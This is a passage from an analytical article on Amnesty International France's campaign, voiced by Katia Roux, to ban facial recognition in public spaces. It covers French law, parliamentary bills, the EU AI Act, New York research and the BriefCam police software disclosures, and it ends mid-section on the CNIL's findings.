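# Katia Roux and Amnesty France's Campaign to Ban Facial Recognition in Public Spaces

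## Katia Roux, Ban the Scan and French law before 2022

Katia Roux works for Amnesty International France, the French section of the human rights organisation. She has been its advocacy officer for freedoms and, later, for technology, presenting its positions to members of parliament and the press. She calls on France to ban facial recognition in public spaces rather than regulate it.

The French were debating that choice well before Amnesty made its case at a parliamentary hearing in December 2022. Three years earlier, the digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique (2020) held a conference on whether to ban, test or regulate facial recognition. The round tables covered commercial uses, public freedoms and possible safeguards, and Cédric O, then secretary of state for digital affairs, gave the closing speech.

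### How a face search works

Facial recognition software turns a face in an image into a numerical template and compares it with other templates. The image can be a passport photograph, a still from a street camera or a picture from social media. The software finds the face, locates what La Quadrature du Net's *Reconnaissance faciale* (2026) calls "key points" on it, and derives the template, also called a facial print. It can then quickly compare that template with those of a whole database of photographs. If the database also holds names, a match links the unknown face to a name.

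Two photographs of the same person rarely produce identical templates, because light, angle and age all change the image. The comparison therefore yields a similarity score, and whoever runs the system chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a possible match. A police search usually produces a list of candidates, ranked by score, for an officer to examine. Raising the threshold keeps more strangers off the list but misses the right person more often. Larger databases also produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search through ten million photographs will return about ten wrong faces on average, whether or not the person sought is in the database.

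Authentication checks whether a person is who they say they are by comparing one face with one template, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identification looks for an unknown person in a database or a crowd by comparing one face with many. Remote biometric identification uses bodily traits to identify people at a distance, usually without their taking part. The traits need not be facial. Deputies who proposed a general ban in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, listed voice, behaviour, emotions, DNA and gait.

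Identification can run in real time on live images or retrospectively on recordings. In real time, a camera can check everyone crossing a square against a list of wanted people, and officers can act on a match while the person is still there. Retrospectively, an investigator can search a police file using a still from a shop's recording of last week's robbery. Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale covered both uses. It would have punished algorithmic identification in public space with up to three years in prison and separately forbidden the same processing of recordings.

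### What French law allowed

French police could use facial recognition for retrospective identification long before the dispute of 2022. The legal basis is the 2012 decree that created the TAJ, a file of criminal antecedents shared by the police and gendarmerie. The decree lets officers record, among other data about suspects, a frontal photograph of the face with "technical characteristics" that permit the use of a facial recognition device. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, could find nothing else in the decree about facial recognition, and no rule on who may run a search, in what circumstances or under whose control. The group argues that such a brief text breaches the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires clear, precise and accessible rules. Its *Reconnaissance faciale et contrôle d'identité* (2026) calls for a total ban on the technology.

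The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has upheld the decree, as even Extinction Rebellion activists acknowledge on their legal wiki. They still contest it because the executive wrote it without a vote in parliament, and because officers run so many searches that nobody can check whether each one was strictly necessary. These are serious objections to the quality of the law, but the searches remain lawful for now.

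The Parafe gates at French airports and international rail terminals, by contrast, authenticate travellers with their participation. A traveller puts a passport on the reader and looks into a camera, and the software compares the live face with the photograph in the passport's chip. A decree also provides the legal basis for these gates.

Data protection law limited the use of facial recognition. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats biometric data used to identify a person as sensitive and forbids processing it except in listed cases, such as when the person gives explicit consent. A separate EU directive, which France wrote into its 1978 data protection act, allows the police to process such data only when absolutely necessary. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, supervises compliance with both sets of rules. The government must seek its opinion before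 creating a biometric database by decree, but need not follow it. The CNIL can also inspect users of the technology, order them to stop and fine any of them except the state. In October 2019 it objected to planned facial recognition gates at two high schools, in Nice and Marseille, as neither necessary nor proportionate.

France had no statute devoted to facial recognition. Parliament had neither authorised the technology by name nor prohibited it, and supporters of regulation and of a ban could both cite this gap.

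### From New York to Hebron

Amnesty's campaign grew out of American policing. In June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, the organisation called for a ban on facial recognition "for mass surveillance purposes", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Amnesty pushes for ban on facial recognition use for mass surveillance*. Part of its evidence came from NIST, the American standards institute, which had measured more false positives among women and African Americans, especially African American women. Patrick Grother, who led the institute's biometric testing, told the trade publication that algorithms differed widely on this point, so bias is a stronger argument against some products than others.

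On 26 January 2021 Amnesty International (2021) launched Ban the Scan, a worldwide campaign that began in New York. Amnesty International USA's *Civil Rights Groups, Lawmakers Call On NYC And NY State* (2021) names the coalition's members, including the local privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), the New York Civil Liberties Union and the city's elected public advocate, Jumaane Williams. The campaigners pointed to the case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist. Police accused him of shouting into an officer's ear at a protest in 2020, and came to his apartment without producing a warrant. According to Amnesty International, the New York Police Department (NYPD) at first confirmed that it had used facial recognition in his case, then failed to disclose adequate records of its use.

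The campaign moved on to Hyderabad, India. Amnesty International France's *La reconnaissance faciale dans nos villes*, a petition to UN member states, said it was almost impossible to walk there without risking exposure to facial recognition. The campaign then turned to the occupied Palestinian territories. For Amnesty International's *Apartheid automatisé* (2023), the French edition of a report on Hebron and East Jerusalem, researchers visited both cities and interviewed residents in May and June 2022. Witnesses described a system called Red Wolf at a Hebron checkpoint that only Palestinian residents have to cross. Soldiers use it to decide who may pass, and it draws on databases that contain only Palestinians' data. Soldiers also carried Blue Wolf, a phone app that ranked military units by the number of faces they had photographed. In East Jerusalem, the police ran Mabat 2000, a camera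 network with facial recognition across the Old City.

Amnesty decided at the outset not to contact the Israeli authorities, citing the safety of its researchers and the risk of leaks, so its research lacks their account of the systems. In a press kit for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Amnesty International France (2025) cited the American, Indian and Palestinian research as evidence that such systems reproduce discrimination. The Hebron findings show how far a state can take the technology under military occupation, but they are weaker evidence of how French police, who answer to French courts, would use it.

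### What the New York research measured

New York is the closer comparison, and Amnesty counted surveillance cameras there. From 4 May 2021 it showed volunteers Google Street View images of the city's road junctions and asked them to mark every camera, with three people examining each junction. The first results appeared in a release of 3 June 2021, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) republished in French. By then, more than 5,500 volunteers had taken part, and the count was 15,280 cameras in three boroughs: 8,220 in Brooklyn, 3,590 in Manhattan and 3,470 in the Bronx. Amnesty International's *Decode Surveillance NYC Methodology* (2022) gives the final count as about 25,500 cameras at 43,406 junctions in all five boroughs, from more than 7,000 volunteers.

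These totals are almost certainly too low. Amnesty took the median of the three counts at each junction, which discards a single volunteer's overcount, and then had experienced volunteers recheck 104 junctions. The comparison suggested that the original volunteers had found 24 to 46 per cent of the cameras on buildings and 23 to 100 per cent of those on street lights, traffic signals and poles.

It is harder to establish who owned the cameras. Amnesty had no ownership records, so it treated cameras on poles as public and cameras on buildings as private. By that test, 87 per cent were private, and only 2,266 were dome cameras on street furniture, the type most likely to belong to the police or the transport department. Amnesty said in the 2021 release that the police could feed images from all 15,280 cameras into face recognition software, but volunteers looking at street photographs could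 not tell whether any officer had done so with a given camera.

The second half of the study compared cameras with stop-and-frisk, the police practice of halting and searching pedestrians on suspicion. Damon Wischik, who ran this analysis for Amnesty, used only the cameras presumed public. He assumed that each could see 120 metres, and worked out how many covered the surroundings of each census tract per 1,000 residents. He then modelled λ, the number of stops per 1,000 residents in 2019, as

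log λ = α + β × (camera exposure) + γ × (Black and Hispanic share of residents)

where the share leaves out residents who are neither Black, Hispanic nor White. Both β and γ came out positive in every borough. In Queens γ was 0.83, which means that a tract with only Black and Hispanic residents would see about 2.3 times as many stops per head as a tract with none, at equal camera exposure. The cameras and the racial mix each went with more stops, and neither accounted for the other.

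Wischik next tested whether non-white districts have more cameras, and the answer varied by borough. They did in Brooklyn and Queens. In the Bronx the same tendency fell just short of the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance, and in Staten Island there was no significant link. Manhattan showed a strong opposite pattern, with fewer cameras where the non-white share was higher. Wischik thought Manhattan was a special case because so many non-residents pass through it. Among the boroughs with the expected pattern, only Queens remained significant at the 5 per cent level when he allowed for income. Amnesty International reported the finding for the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens in *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine*, on the campaign's website, and left out Manhattan.

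The study supports the claim that people who live where the police stop more pedestrians also live near more public cameras, but it cannot show that cameras cause stops. The model includes no crime rate, and police may well install cameras and stop people in the same places for the same reasons. Wischik also found no link between camera exposure and the chance that a person stopped was innocent, though one might expect such a link if cameras led officers into groundless stops. City Hall, meanwhile, read the crime figures as a reason for more of the technology. NY City Lens' *Advocates Warn Against Racial Bias of 'Digital Stop-and-Frisk'* (2022) reports Mayor Eric Adams's plan to expand it alongside a 38.5 per cent rise in crime in January 2022 over a year earlier.

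Evidence of actual searches came from a lawsuit. In September 2020, Amnesty requested the NYPD's records on its surveillance of that year's protests, and the department refused. S.T.O.P. and a law firm sued on Amnesty's behalf, and in 2022 a New York court ordered the release of more than 2,700 documents. Amnesty International USA (2025) published the first findings in November 2025. The police had stopped tracking the accuracy of their face searches in 2015, after finding the error rate too high. On New Year's Eve 2019, they ran a search on two men in Times Square after a report that the men were not dancing and that one had shouted into his phone in "a Middle Eastern language". In June 2020, they used the software to identify a protester over a hyperbolic social media post about the police. The plaintiffs chose these examples, which do not show how often such searches happened. By Amnesty's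 count, the NYPD used facial recognition in 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019. The examples are more relevant to the French argument than the camera map is, because they show officers searching for people who had done little or nothing, in a department that had a written policy on the technology.

### What Amnesty wants prohibited

*La France ne doit pas devenir la championne de la surveillance*, Amnesty International France's petition to the president of the Republic, contains the fullest French statement of the demand. It was written between the 2023 Olympics law and the EU's AI Act. Amnesty asks France to support a worldwide ban on the use, development, production, sale and export of facial recognition systems for identification, by both state bodies and private actors. The ban would cover a French company that sold such a system only abroad and a supermarket that scanned its customers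 for known shoplifters.

The phrase "for identification" replaced the "mass surveillance purposes" of 2020. Under the older wording, a police force could argue that searching for one robber in the TAJ is not mass surveillance. Amnesty International's *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights*, a November 2025 submission to a UN expert, rejects that argument by defining one-to-many identification as itself "built upon mass surveillance" and incompatible with human rights. The ban would not cover authentication, so it would not affect the Parafe gates.

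Amnesty's wording has not been consistent, however. Elsewhere in the petition to the president, it asks France to prohibit "biometric recognition" with no such limit, which taken literally would ban the gates too. Amnesty International France's *Fiche thématique : surveillance en France* (2023), a briefing for members, says the technology must never operate in public or publicly accessible spaces. That is close to Roux's own wording, and it leaves some doubt about whether the ban would cover a search that an investigator runs at a desk.

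### The "global security" bill

Amnesty first applied the campaign's demand to French legislation in March 2021. The National Assembly had passed a "global security" bill the previous November, and the Senate was about to take it up. The bill widened the use of body cameras by police, allowed them to film from drones in many circumstances, and made it a crime to publish images of identifiable officers with the aim of harming them physically or psychologically, punishable by a year in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros. Amnesty International objected to all three measures, and added that members of parliament had "refrained from explicitly excluding" the use of facial recognition software on police footage.

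Amnesty objected to an omission in the bill and did not claim that the bill authorised face recognition. A supporter could fairly reply that data protection law still applied and that the police would need a legal basis for any such processing. That reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because a single phrase in a decree had been a sufficient legal basis in the case of the TAJ. In May 2021 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews statutes before they take effect, struck down most of the drone provisions and the offence concerning images of police officers.

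## The argument for a ban instead of regulation, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 and 2023, members of both houses of the French parliament drew up plans for facial recognition in public places. Each plan banned most uses and allowed a few under supervision, an approach Amnesty rejected altogether.

### Two plans from parliament

The Senate moved first, in May 2022, when Daubresse, de Belenet and Durain (2022) made 30 proposals for its law committee in *La reconnaissance biométrique dans l'espace public*. They wanted to ban social scoring, sorting people by ethnic origin, sex or sexual orientation, analysing emotions, and real-time biometric surveillance in public space, with narrow exceptions to most of these bans. They would have allowed authentication with the person's consent, for example at a secure entrance. Parliament could permit some other uses for a three-year trial, with an independent committee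 publishing its evaluation. One was searching recordings for people involved in the most serious offences, under a magistrate's control. Police could also search live images to find a dangerous fugitive or protect a major event from terrorism, but never at demonstrations or near places of worship.

Daubresse and de Belenet turned the proposals into a bill, which the Senate passed on 12 June 2023. Bas (2023), in *Proposition de loi relative à la reconnaissance biométrique dans l'espace public*, explains how the law committee tightened it. The committee judged retrospective identification as intrusive as real-time identification, and extended the ban to both. It also stopped the government from creating further exceptions by decree, as it had done for the TAJ. The version in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à la reconnaissance biométrique dans l'espace public* (2024) contains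 these main exceptions:

| Use | Purpose | Who authorises it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, on recordings | Terrorism, arms offences, violence punishable by five years or more, missing persons and fugitives | Prosecutor or investigating judge | Images already in the case file |
| Intelligence services, on recordings | Terrorism | Prime minister | One month, renewable |
| Intelligence services, live | Terrorist threats to major sporting, leisure or cultural events | Prime minister | 48 hours, renewable |
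| Police, live | Terrorism, threats to the nation's fundamental interests, organised crime, missing minors | Prosecutor or investigating judge; a separate judge for renewals | 24 hours (prosecutor) or 48 hours (judge), renewable |

The bill's exceptions were only partly judge-authorised, although supporters of such exceptions often describe them that way. A prosecutor could approve the first day of a live search, and nobody could appeal against the approval. The committee also added an article allowing police to keep using facial recognition to search the TAJ for the perpetrator of any criminal offence, and left it outside the three-year limit. The article would have given the most common police use of the technology a lasting basis in statute. A year later, the Assembly's law committee had still not put the bill on its agenda, according to the CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace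 public* (2024), an opinion from France's national human rights commission. The Senate sent the bill to the newly elected Assembly in July 2024.

The Assembly had meanwhile held its own inquiry. *Les enjeux de l'utilisation d'images de sécurité dans le domaine public* (Gosselin and Latombe, 2023), published in April, drew on 47 hearings and made 41 recommendations. The two deputies proposed a two-year trial in the districts of five courts, in which a magistrate could authorise police to trace a suspect's route through recorded images. They would also have allowed live searches for terrorists in cases of extreme urgency, for dangerous members of organised crime and for abducted children. Police would have to prove that no less intrusive method would work, and each authorisation would last at most 144 hours. The deputies opposed any use by local authorities or for crowd control.

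Police chiefs and unions had told the deputies that they wanted the technology mainly to find wanted people. The deputies also cited the Conseil d'État's point that AI systems can clear suspects and help find victims. They feared that if France did not test the technology itself, it would later have to buy foreign software that ignored European data protection standards.

### What the mission heard from Roux

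Roux appeared before the mission on 14 December 2022, at a round table with Nathalie Tehio of the Ligue des droits de l'homme, another French human rights group. Gosselin and Latombe list Roux as Amnesty's only representative but do not quote her. They summarise the evidence in one sentence, writing that Amnesty's representatives expressed opposition "par principe" (on principle) to systems that use biometric data. They then cite an article on Amnesty's website for the claims that facial recognition violates privacy, threatens the right to protest and undermines non-discrimination.

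Amnesty International France wrote in its own, equally short note of the hearing that it had reiterated that biometric identification is incompatible with human rights. The two accounts differ in scope, as do Amnesty's own statements of its demand. Amnesty's account is narrower, covering only identification, and fits its main demand better. The deputies may have condensed what they heard.

Gosselin and Latombe called such fears legitimate but concluded that the law could contain sufficient guarantees. This did not directly answer Roux, because they framed the question differently, asking whether each use was necessary and proportionate. La Quadrature du Net told them that parliament should judge the technology as a whole, and Amnesty's opposition on principle implies the same.

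### The argument step by step

Amnesty's case for prohibition can be set out as follows:

1. To identify some people in a crowd, the police must scan everyone in it.
2. People who fear being identified are less willing to protest.
3. The harm falls more heavily on groups that already face discrimination.
4. No technical or legal safeguard can remove these risks entirely.
5. The state must therefore prohibit the use, whatever the purpose.

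The four premises come from Amnesty documents. The May 2023 briefing by Amnesty International France covers deterrence, discrimination and the failure of safeguards. It also says that the technology permits mass surveillance, and Amnesty's 2025 submission to a UN expert makes the point about scanning more directly. Roux argued for the conclusion at the hearing. In a June 2024 interview with the news site Context, she added two points of her own, saying that the exceptions to a ban cover the most problematic situations and that campaigners had to act before the police used the technology, because afterwards would be "too late".

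The point about scanning is correct for live cameras, because the software has to check a face before it can rule that person out. The CNIL gave a similar warning in 2019 about a move from watching selected individuals to watching everyone to identify a few. The usual reply is that the system can delete the templates of people who do not match, as Gosselin and Latombe proposed. Deletion makes the intrusion much shorter, but everyone is still checked. The point applies less well to a TAJ search, because the file had photographs in about eight million records in 2018, which is a very large group but not everyone who passes through a public space.

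Supporters of regulation partly accept the point about protest. Bas wrote that citizens might give up demonstrating for fear of misuse if the technology spread without a legal framework. A framework would reassure people only if they knew the rules and trusted the police to follow them, since nobody can tell what software a camera is running by looking at it. The senators originally proposed forbidding live identification at demonstrations outright. The bill the Senate passed has no such express rule. Its exception for intelligence services covers only sporting, leisure and cultural events, but its exception for criminal investigations does not list any excluded places. Neither Amnesty's briefing nor Bas gives a measurement of how many people would stay away from demonstrations, so the deterrent effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

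The claim of unequal harm covers two problems. Software may make more mistakes with some faces than with others, as the American tests that Amnesty cited in 2020 found. Police may also use accurate software on some groups more than others, which was the concern behind Amnesty's New York research. Testing and certification, which Gosselin and Latombe recommended, can reduce the mistakes. Unequal use depends on who is on the watchlist and where the cameras are, and a judge who examines one request at a time may never see that pattern.

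The best French evidence that safeguards fail comes from Gosselin and Latombe, deputies who wanted to regulate facial recognition. They reported that police and gendarmes ran about 616,000 face searches in the TAJ in 2021, without needing a magistrate's approval. The system logged what officers did, but the deputies found that the courts lacked the means to check it properly. A magistrates' union told them that officers had put photographs from social media into the software, which the rules do not allow. The TAJ was also out of date, with a shortfall of about 974,000 corrections in 2020.

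A supporter of regulation can answer that these are reasons to enforce the rules better. The deputies concluded the same, and asked for the system to record the origin of every photograph that officers submit. A court can also supervise a few live searches a year far more closely than 616,000 file searches. But another safeguard, the human operator who checks each alert, is weaker than it looks because, as the CNCDH points out, people tend to follow a computer's suggestions. The CNCDH was writing about software that flags events on camera. That software also records every alert, which makes operators more reluctant to ignore one, and the same pressure would apply to a face match.

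Even if no safeguard is perfect, that alone does not justify a ban. Democracies permit phone taps and house searches under a warrant, although no rule removes the risk of abuse there either. The case for a ban also depends on Amnesty International France's judgement, in its briefing, that the risk of abuse is too great and the consequences too serious. Most of the disagreement is about that judgement. Amnesty's case is weakest when a child has been abducted and a judge allows police to look for one face at one railway station for a few hours.

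Roux's warning about timing is the most promising answer to that example. Once the state has bought the software and trained the officers for rare emergencies, it can easily add another purpose. France's 1995 statute allowed cameras in public places for five purposes, and the CNCDH now counts eleven, including preventing illegal dumping. This precedent shows that such lists tend to grow, but parliament may have been right to extend them, and a time limit like the Senate's three years would at least force another vote.

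### What better accuracy changes

Campaigners have long cited the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff as proof that facial recognition does not work. South Wales Police scanned the crowds against a watchlist and received 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 (93 per cent) were wrong.

London's figures are very different. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives 10 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned, or 0.0003 per cent. If every arrest followed a correct alert, at most 10 of 972 alerts were wrong, about 1 per cent.

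The latest results, from the British Transport Police, look like a failure by comparison. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by a British campaign group, says that the force scanned over 330,000 faces and received a single alert, which was wrong. Yet one false alert in 330,000 faces is also 0.0003 per cent. The difference lies in how many wanted people the software recognised:

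share of alerts that are wrong = fN / (fN + dW)

Here N is the number of faces scanned, f the rate of false alerts per face, W the number of wanted people who walk past, and d the share of them that the software recognises. In London fN was 10 and dW was at least 962. At the stations fN was 1 and dW was zero, so the only alert was wrong. One alert is too few to judge the software by, but the comparison shows why a low error rate per face does not guarantee reliable alerts, and why police get better results where wanted people are common. d cannot be calculated from the published figures because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

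Eight of the ten false alerts in the London figures concerned Black people, an imbalance that the police called statistically insignificant in so small a sample. The probability of getting eight or more by chance depends on the share of people scanned who were Black. It is about 5 per cent if half were Black, and about 1 in 2,400 if a quarter were.

Better accuracy weakens the argument from wrongful stops, and Amnesty can no longer base its case on Cardiff. But accuracy does not change the number of people scanned. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* counts more than 3.5 million faces scanned in London in 2025 for 1,010 arrests, about 3,500 faces for each arrest. Error-free software would still have scanned them all, and protesters have more reason to fear accurate software. Police would also still decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to park the van. However, a system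 that finds more suspects with fewer mistakes is easier to defend as proportionate. An English court has since upheld the London force's use of the technology, as the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports.

### What the AI Act forbids

In 2021 the European Commission proposed to ban police from using real-time identification in public, with exceptions. On 14 June 2023, two days after the French Senate passed its bill, the European Parliament voted to ban real-time facial surveillance. Patrick Breyer, a member of that parliament, celebrated the result in *Historic vote* (2023). The final compromise with the member states restored the exceptions.

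The AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
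- to locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of offence, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The Commission had first proposed 32 kinds of offence and a three-year threshold. The shorter list still includes drug trafficking and armed robbery. Police may look only for specific, named targets, and need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. A member state must pass a law permitting the use before any of the exceptions takes effect there, and it may choose stricter rules than the Act's.

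The Act treats retrospective searches as high-risk but does not prohibit them. Police who search recordings for a suspect must obtain authorisation within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. An ordinary TAJ search closely fits that exemption.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, including the authorisation of retrospective searches, were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed them. The new date for biometric systems is 2 December 2027. Until then, French police have to comply only with national and data protection law when they search recordings.

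### "This is not a ban"

Roux spoke to Context about such rules before the Paris Olympics, where the authorities had promised not to use facial recognition. "This is not a ban," she said. "That's actually an authorisation for law enforcement agencies." She argued that people accept a prohibition with a few exceptions as reasonable, although the excepted situations "are the most problematic ones". The article does not name the law she meant, but her description fits the AI Act.

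She is right that the Act does not contain the ban Amnesty wants. Its exceptions cover finding wanted people, the main reason police give for wanting live identification, and national security falls outside its scope. Her second sentence goes too far. The Act gives French police no authority to use these exceptions until parliament passes a law, and parliament had passed none when she spoke. The Act also leaves France free to adopt a complete ban, as Martin, Panot and colleagues (2025) later proposed in *Proposition de loi visant à l'interdiction de la reconnaissance faciale*. Her claim is stronger politically, because a government that wants live identification can now present its bill as applying a European standard.

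The exceptions involve the agencies with the power to arrest, so a mistake or an abuse does the most harm to the person concerned. They also include the cases in which a match could save a life. Whether they are the most problematic cases depends on how one weighs that harm against that benefit.

The CNCDH took a position close to Roux's in a unanimous opinion on 20 June 2024. It found that the final AI Act had narrowed some exceptions but still allowed wide use of the technology. It recommended that France prohibit remote biometric identification in public places except in response to a serious and imminent threat to life, to people's safety or to vital installations. The body of the opinion applies the ban to all remote identification, but the formal recommendation mentions only real-time use, so the commission's position on recordings is unclear. Under its rule, police could search live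 images to stop an attack, but not to find a drug trafficker or someone who committed an armed robbery a month earlier.

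## The BriefCam disclosures of November 2023 and the official inquiries

While parliament debated which uses of facial recognition to allow, some police services already had a face search in software they had bought for another purpose. The software came from BriefCam, an Israeli company that Canon has owned since 2018. The investigative news site Disclose broke the news on 14 November 2023 in *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software*. Citing internal documents from the interior ministry, it reported that the ministry had concealed the software for eight years and that officers were using its face search illegally.

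### How BriefCam searches video

BriefCam's software detects everything that moves in a recording and notes the time. It then shows people and vehicles from different moments together in one short clip, so an officer can review hours of footage in minutes. After the disclosures, the interior minister's office ordered an inquiry by three of the ministry's inspectorates. Their report, *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), explains why investigators wanted such a tool. In the case of the terrorist Mohamed Merah in 2012, one investigator needed a year and a half to watch 10,000 hours of video.

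An officer can also filter a recording by clothing, bag, vehicle type, colour, direction of travel, or whether a person appears to be a man, a woman or a child. In one case, footage of a violent assault by someone on a scooter was too poor to show a face, but the attacker wore a distinctive two-tone T-shirt. Investigators fed the town's recordings from the following days into BriefCam. It found someone in an identical shirt almost ten days after the assault, which led to an arrest. BriefCam added a search for number plates in March 2020.

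According to the inspectors, the clothing search compares the pixels of the images and creates no biometric template. The face function, which BriefCam added in a November 2018 update without drawing users' attention to it, does create templates. An officer can load up to 500 photographs from outside the video, and the software compares them with the faces in the recording. The software gives each image one to three stars, depending on how confidently it can extract the facial features. According to the user manual, which La Quadrature du Net passed to Disclose, the user selects one or more faces and clicks a button beside the video.

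The function is on by default, and only the software's administrator can turn it off. The inspectors found that most users were also administrators, so this restriction is weak.

### What Disclose documented

In 2015 the police in Seine-et-Marne, east of Paris, tested BriefCam's software. The inspectors later established that officers there had discovered it at Milipol, a security trade fair. The French distributor lent them a copy. From 2017 the police in Rhône, Nord, Alpes-Maritimes and Haute-Garonne also had it, as did a technical unit that handles wiretaps and infiltration. The judicial police, the police prefectures of Paris and Marseille, and the gendarmerie followed.

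The national police should have assessed the software's effect on privacy and declared it to the CNIL. By May 2023 they had done neither, and the emails show that some officials knew it was undeclared. At the end of 2020 one wrote that, since nobody had declared the tool, "it seems preferable not to talk about it". A few months later another senior officer repeated that the police had never declared it. In November 2022 a third listed faces and number plates among the software's features, along with "more 'sensitive'" ones such as sex and age, and mentioned real-time analysis.

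In May 2023 an official in the public security directorate warned superiors that officers must not use any face matching outside strict legal limits, "especially" with BriefCam. The police nevertheless renewed the licences for Rhône, Nord and Seine-et-Marne before that summer, until the end of the year. They paid from a fund of money seized from drug traffickers, normally meant for fighting trafficking and preventing addiction.

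These documents are good evidence that the police bought the software, deployed it widely and knew it could match faces, but they do not show anyone using it to match faces. Disclose based its claim that officers "actively used" the face function without judicial control on an unnamed source in the police. In the only sentence Disclose quoted, the source said that any officer in an equipped service could ask to use BriefCam by sending in a video or photograph. That describes easy access to the software, but not necessarily to its face search. Biometric Update's *French police may have been unlawfully using facial recognition since 2015* noted at the time that no specific police use of the function had been confirmed.

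The email about real-time analysis probably described BriefCam's wider product range. The company sells a separate product for live images, and the inspectors found that the police and gendarmerie had only ever owned the product for recordings.

### Reactions

La Quadrature du Net's *French National Police Use of AI-Powered Video-Surveillance Subject to Criminal Law* appeared the same day. The group pointed out that unlawfully collecting personal data carries up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros, and that civil servants must report offences to the prosecutor. It also suggested that paying for licences from the drug fund could amount to misappropriation of public money. The inspectors, by contrast, took the funding as a sign that the software was meant for criminal investigations, since most of the licences had been paid for from seized assets and anti-drug money.

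A court would have to decide whether any official committed a crime. The emails are stronger evidence that officials knew about the missing declaration than that they knew about illegal face searches. In November 2024, the left-wing deputy Saintoul asked what sanctions and prosecutions had followed, in a question titled *Utilisation illégale du logiciel Briefcam par la police nationale*. The ministry replied in June 2025 and did not mention any.

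The interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced an inquiry on 17 November 2023, and the gendarmerie suspended its use of BriefCam that day. The inspectors' instructions, dated 24 November, asked them to "make sure" that nobody had used the face function, rather than to find out whether anyone had. The national police inspectorate, one of the three involved, had itself held two BriefCam licences since 2021. In the Assemblée nationale, opposition deputies tabled a resolution based on Disclose's account.

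No dated statement by Roux about BriefCam has been found, nor has a direct response from Amnesty International France to the disclosures. But the organisation's general demands are relevant to the software. Its May 2023 briefing objected to tools that can follow people and single them out wherever they go, as Amnesty International France told its members. Its petition to the president asks for a ban on biometric categorisation as well as recognition. Depending on the definition of "biometric", this wording could cover BriefCam's filters for sex and age, even in a version without the face function.

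### One illegal search among 563 uses

The inspectors finished their report in February 2024, and the ministry published it on 28 October. They found a much smaller operation than Disclose's article suggested. The police and gendarmerie had 57 working licences, and 29 licences included the face function. Officers reported 563 uses of the software: 177 by the police since 2015, and 386 by the gendarmerie in 2022 and 2023. Seven of the 18 police services with the software had used it once or never.

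Only one of the 563 uses involved the face function. In that case, during the riots of summer 2023, investigators loaded photographs of suspects, including some from the TAJ. The software recognised some of the suspects in street recordings, but further investigation ruled out their involvement and officers arrested none of them. The inspectors took this as proof that human judgement remains decisive. The case also illustrates one of Amnesty's concerns, because software that worked correctly had linked people to a riot they had played no part in.

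The figure of one is a minimum, because BriefCam's logs disappear after 365 days and never record which function an officer used. The inspectors therefore relied on what officers told them, largely from memory, and said they were certain of the officers' good faith. The CNIL could not check either, because the gendarmerie's criminal intelligence service had uninstalled the software two months before CNIL staff visited in May 2024.

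A date in the CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) adds to the uncertainty. Gendarmes told the CNIL that the function had worked more like a search for similar appearance. The CNIL rejected that description, citing an internal note about a face search in a criminal investigation. But the decision dates the note to 10 January 2023, months before the riots. The year may be a mistake for 2024. If the date is correct, the note must describe an earlier search.

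The evidence does not support Disclose's phrase "actively used", but it does not prove that there was only one search either. It is fairly strong evidence that face searches were not numerous, because many services hardly opened the tool. The inspectors add that robbers often wear masks and that night recordings are poor, so a face search would seldom have helped.

### What the law required

The inspectors and the CNIL agreed that the police may use video analysis on recordings. French law has a category, *logiciels de rapprochement judiciaire*, for software that helps investigators connect evidence, and a 2012 decree sets the conditions for its use. The force must first send the CNIL a declaration of compliance. A magistrate must authorise the software in each investigation, although authorisation is presumed when police are investigating an offence just committed, unless the prosecutor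 objects. The case file must mention the software.

The ministry took eight years to place BriefCam in this category. In February 2017 police headquarters asked the ministry's lawyers for a decree on video analysis but received no reply. The lawyers settled on the existing category only in January 2023. Until then, officers never asked a magistrate to authorise BriefCam and never mentioned it in a case file. The inspectors observe that a legal challenge to these cases is unlikely because the files do not show that officers used the software.

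Using BriefCam's face-matching function was illegal even with a magistrate's approval, because the decree on the TAJ was the only law or decree that authorised face matching in criminal investigations. Police headquarters had reminded its services of the prohibition on 6 February 2023, some months before the riots. The gendarmerie sent no such reminder.

The inspectors concluded that the police should resume using BriefCam at once, without facial recognition, until a state-built replacement called Système V was ready. They made seven recommendations, including legal review before any purchase, but did not recommend logging which functions officers use.

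### The CNIL's orders

The CNIL published its findings on 5 December 2024. It had found no real-time facial recognition by the police or gendarmerie, according to the CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024). It held that the ministry had broken the law in three ways:

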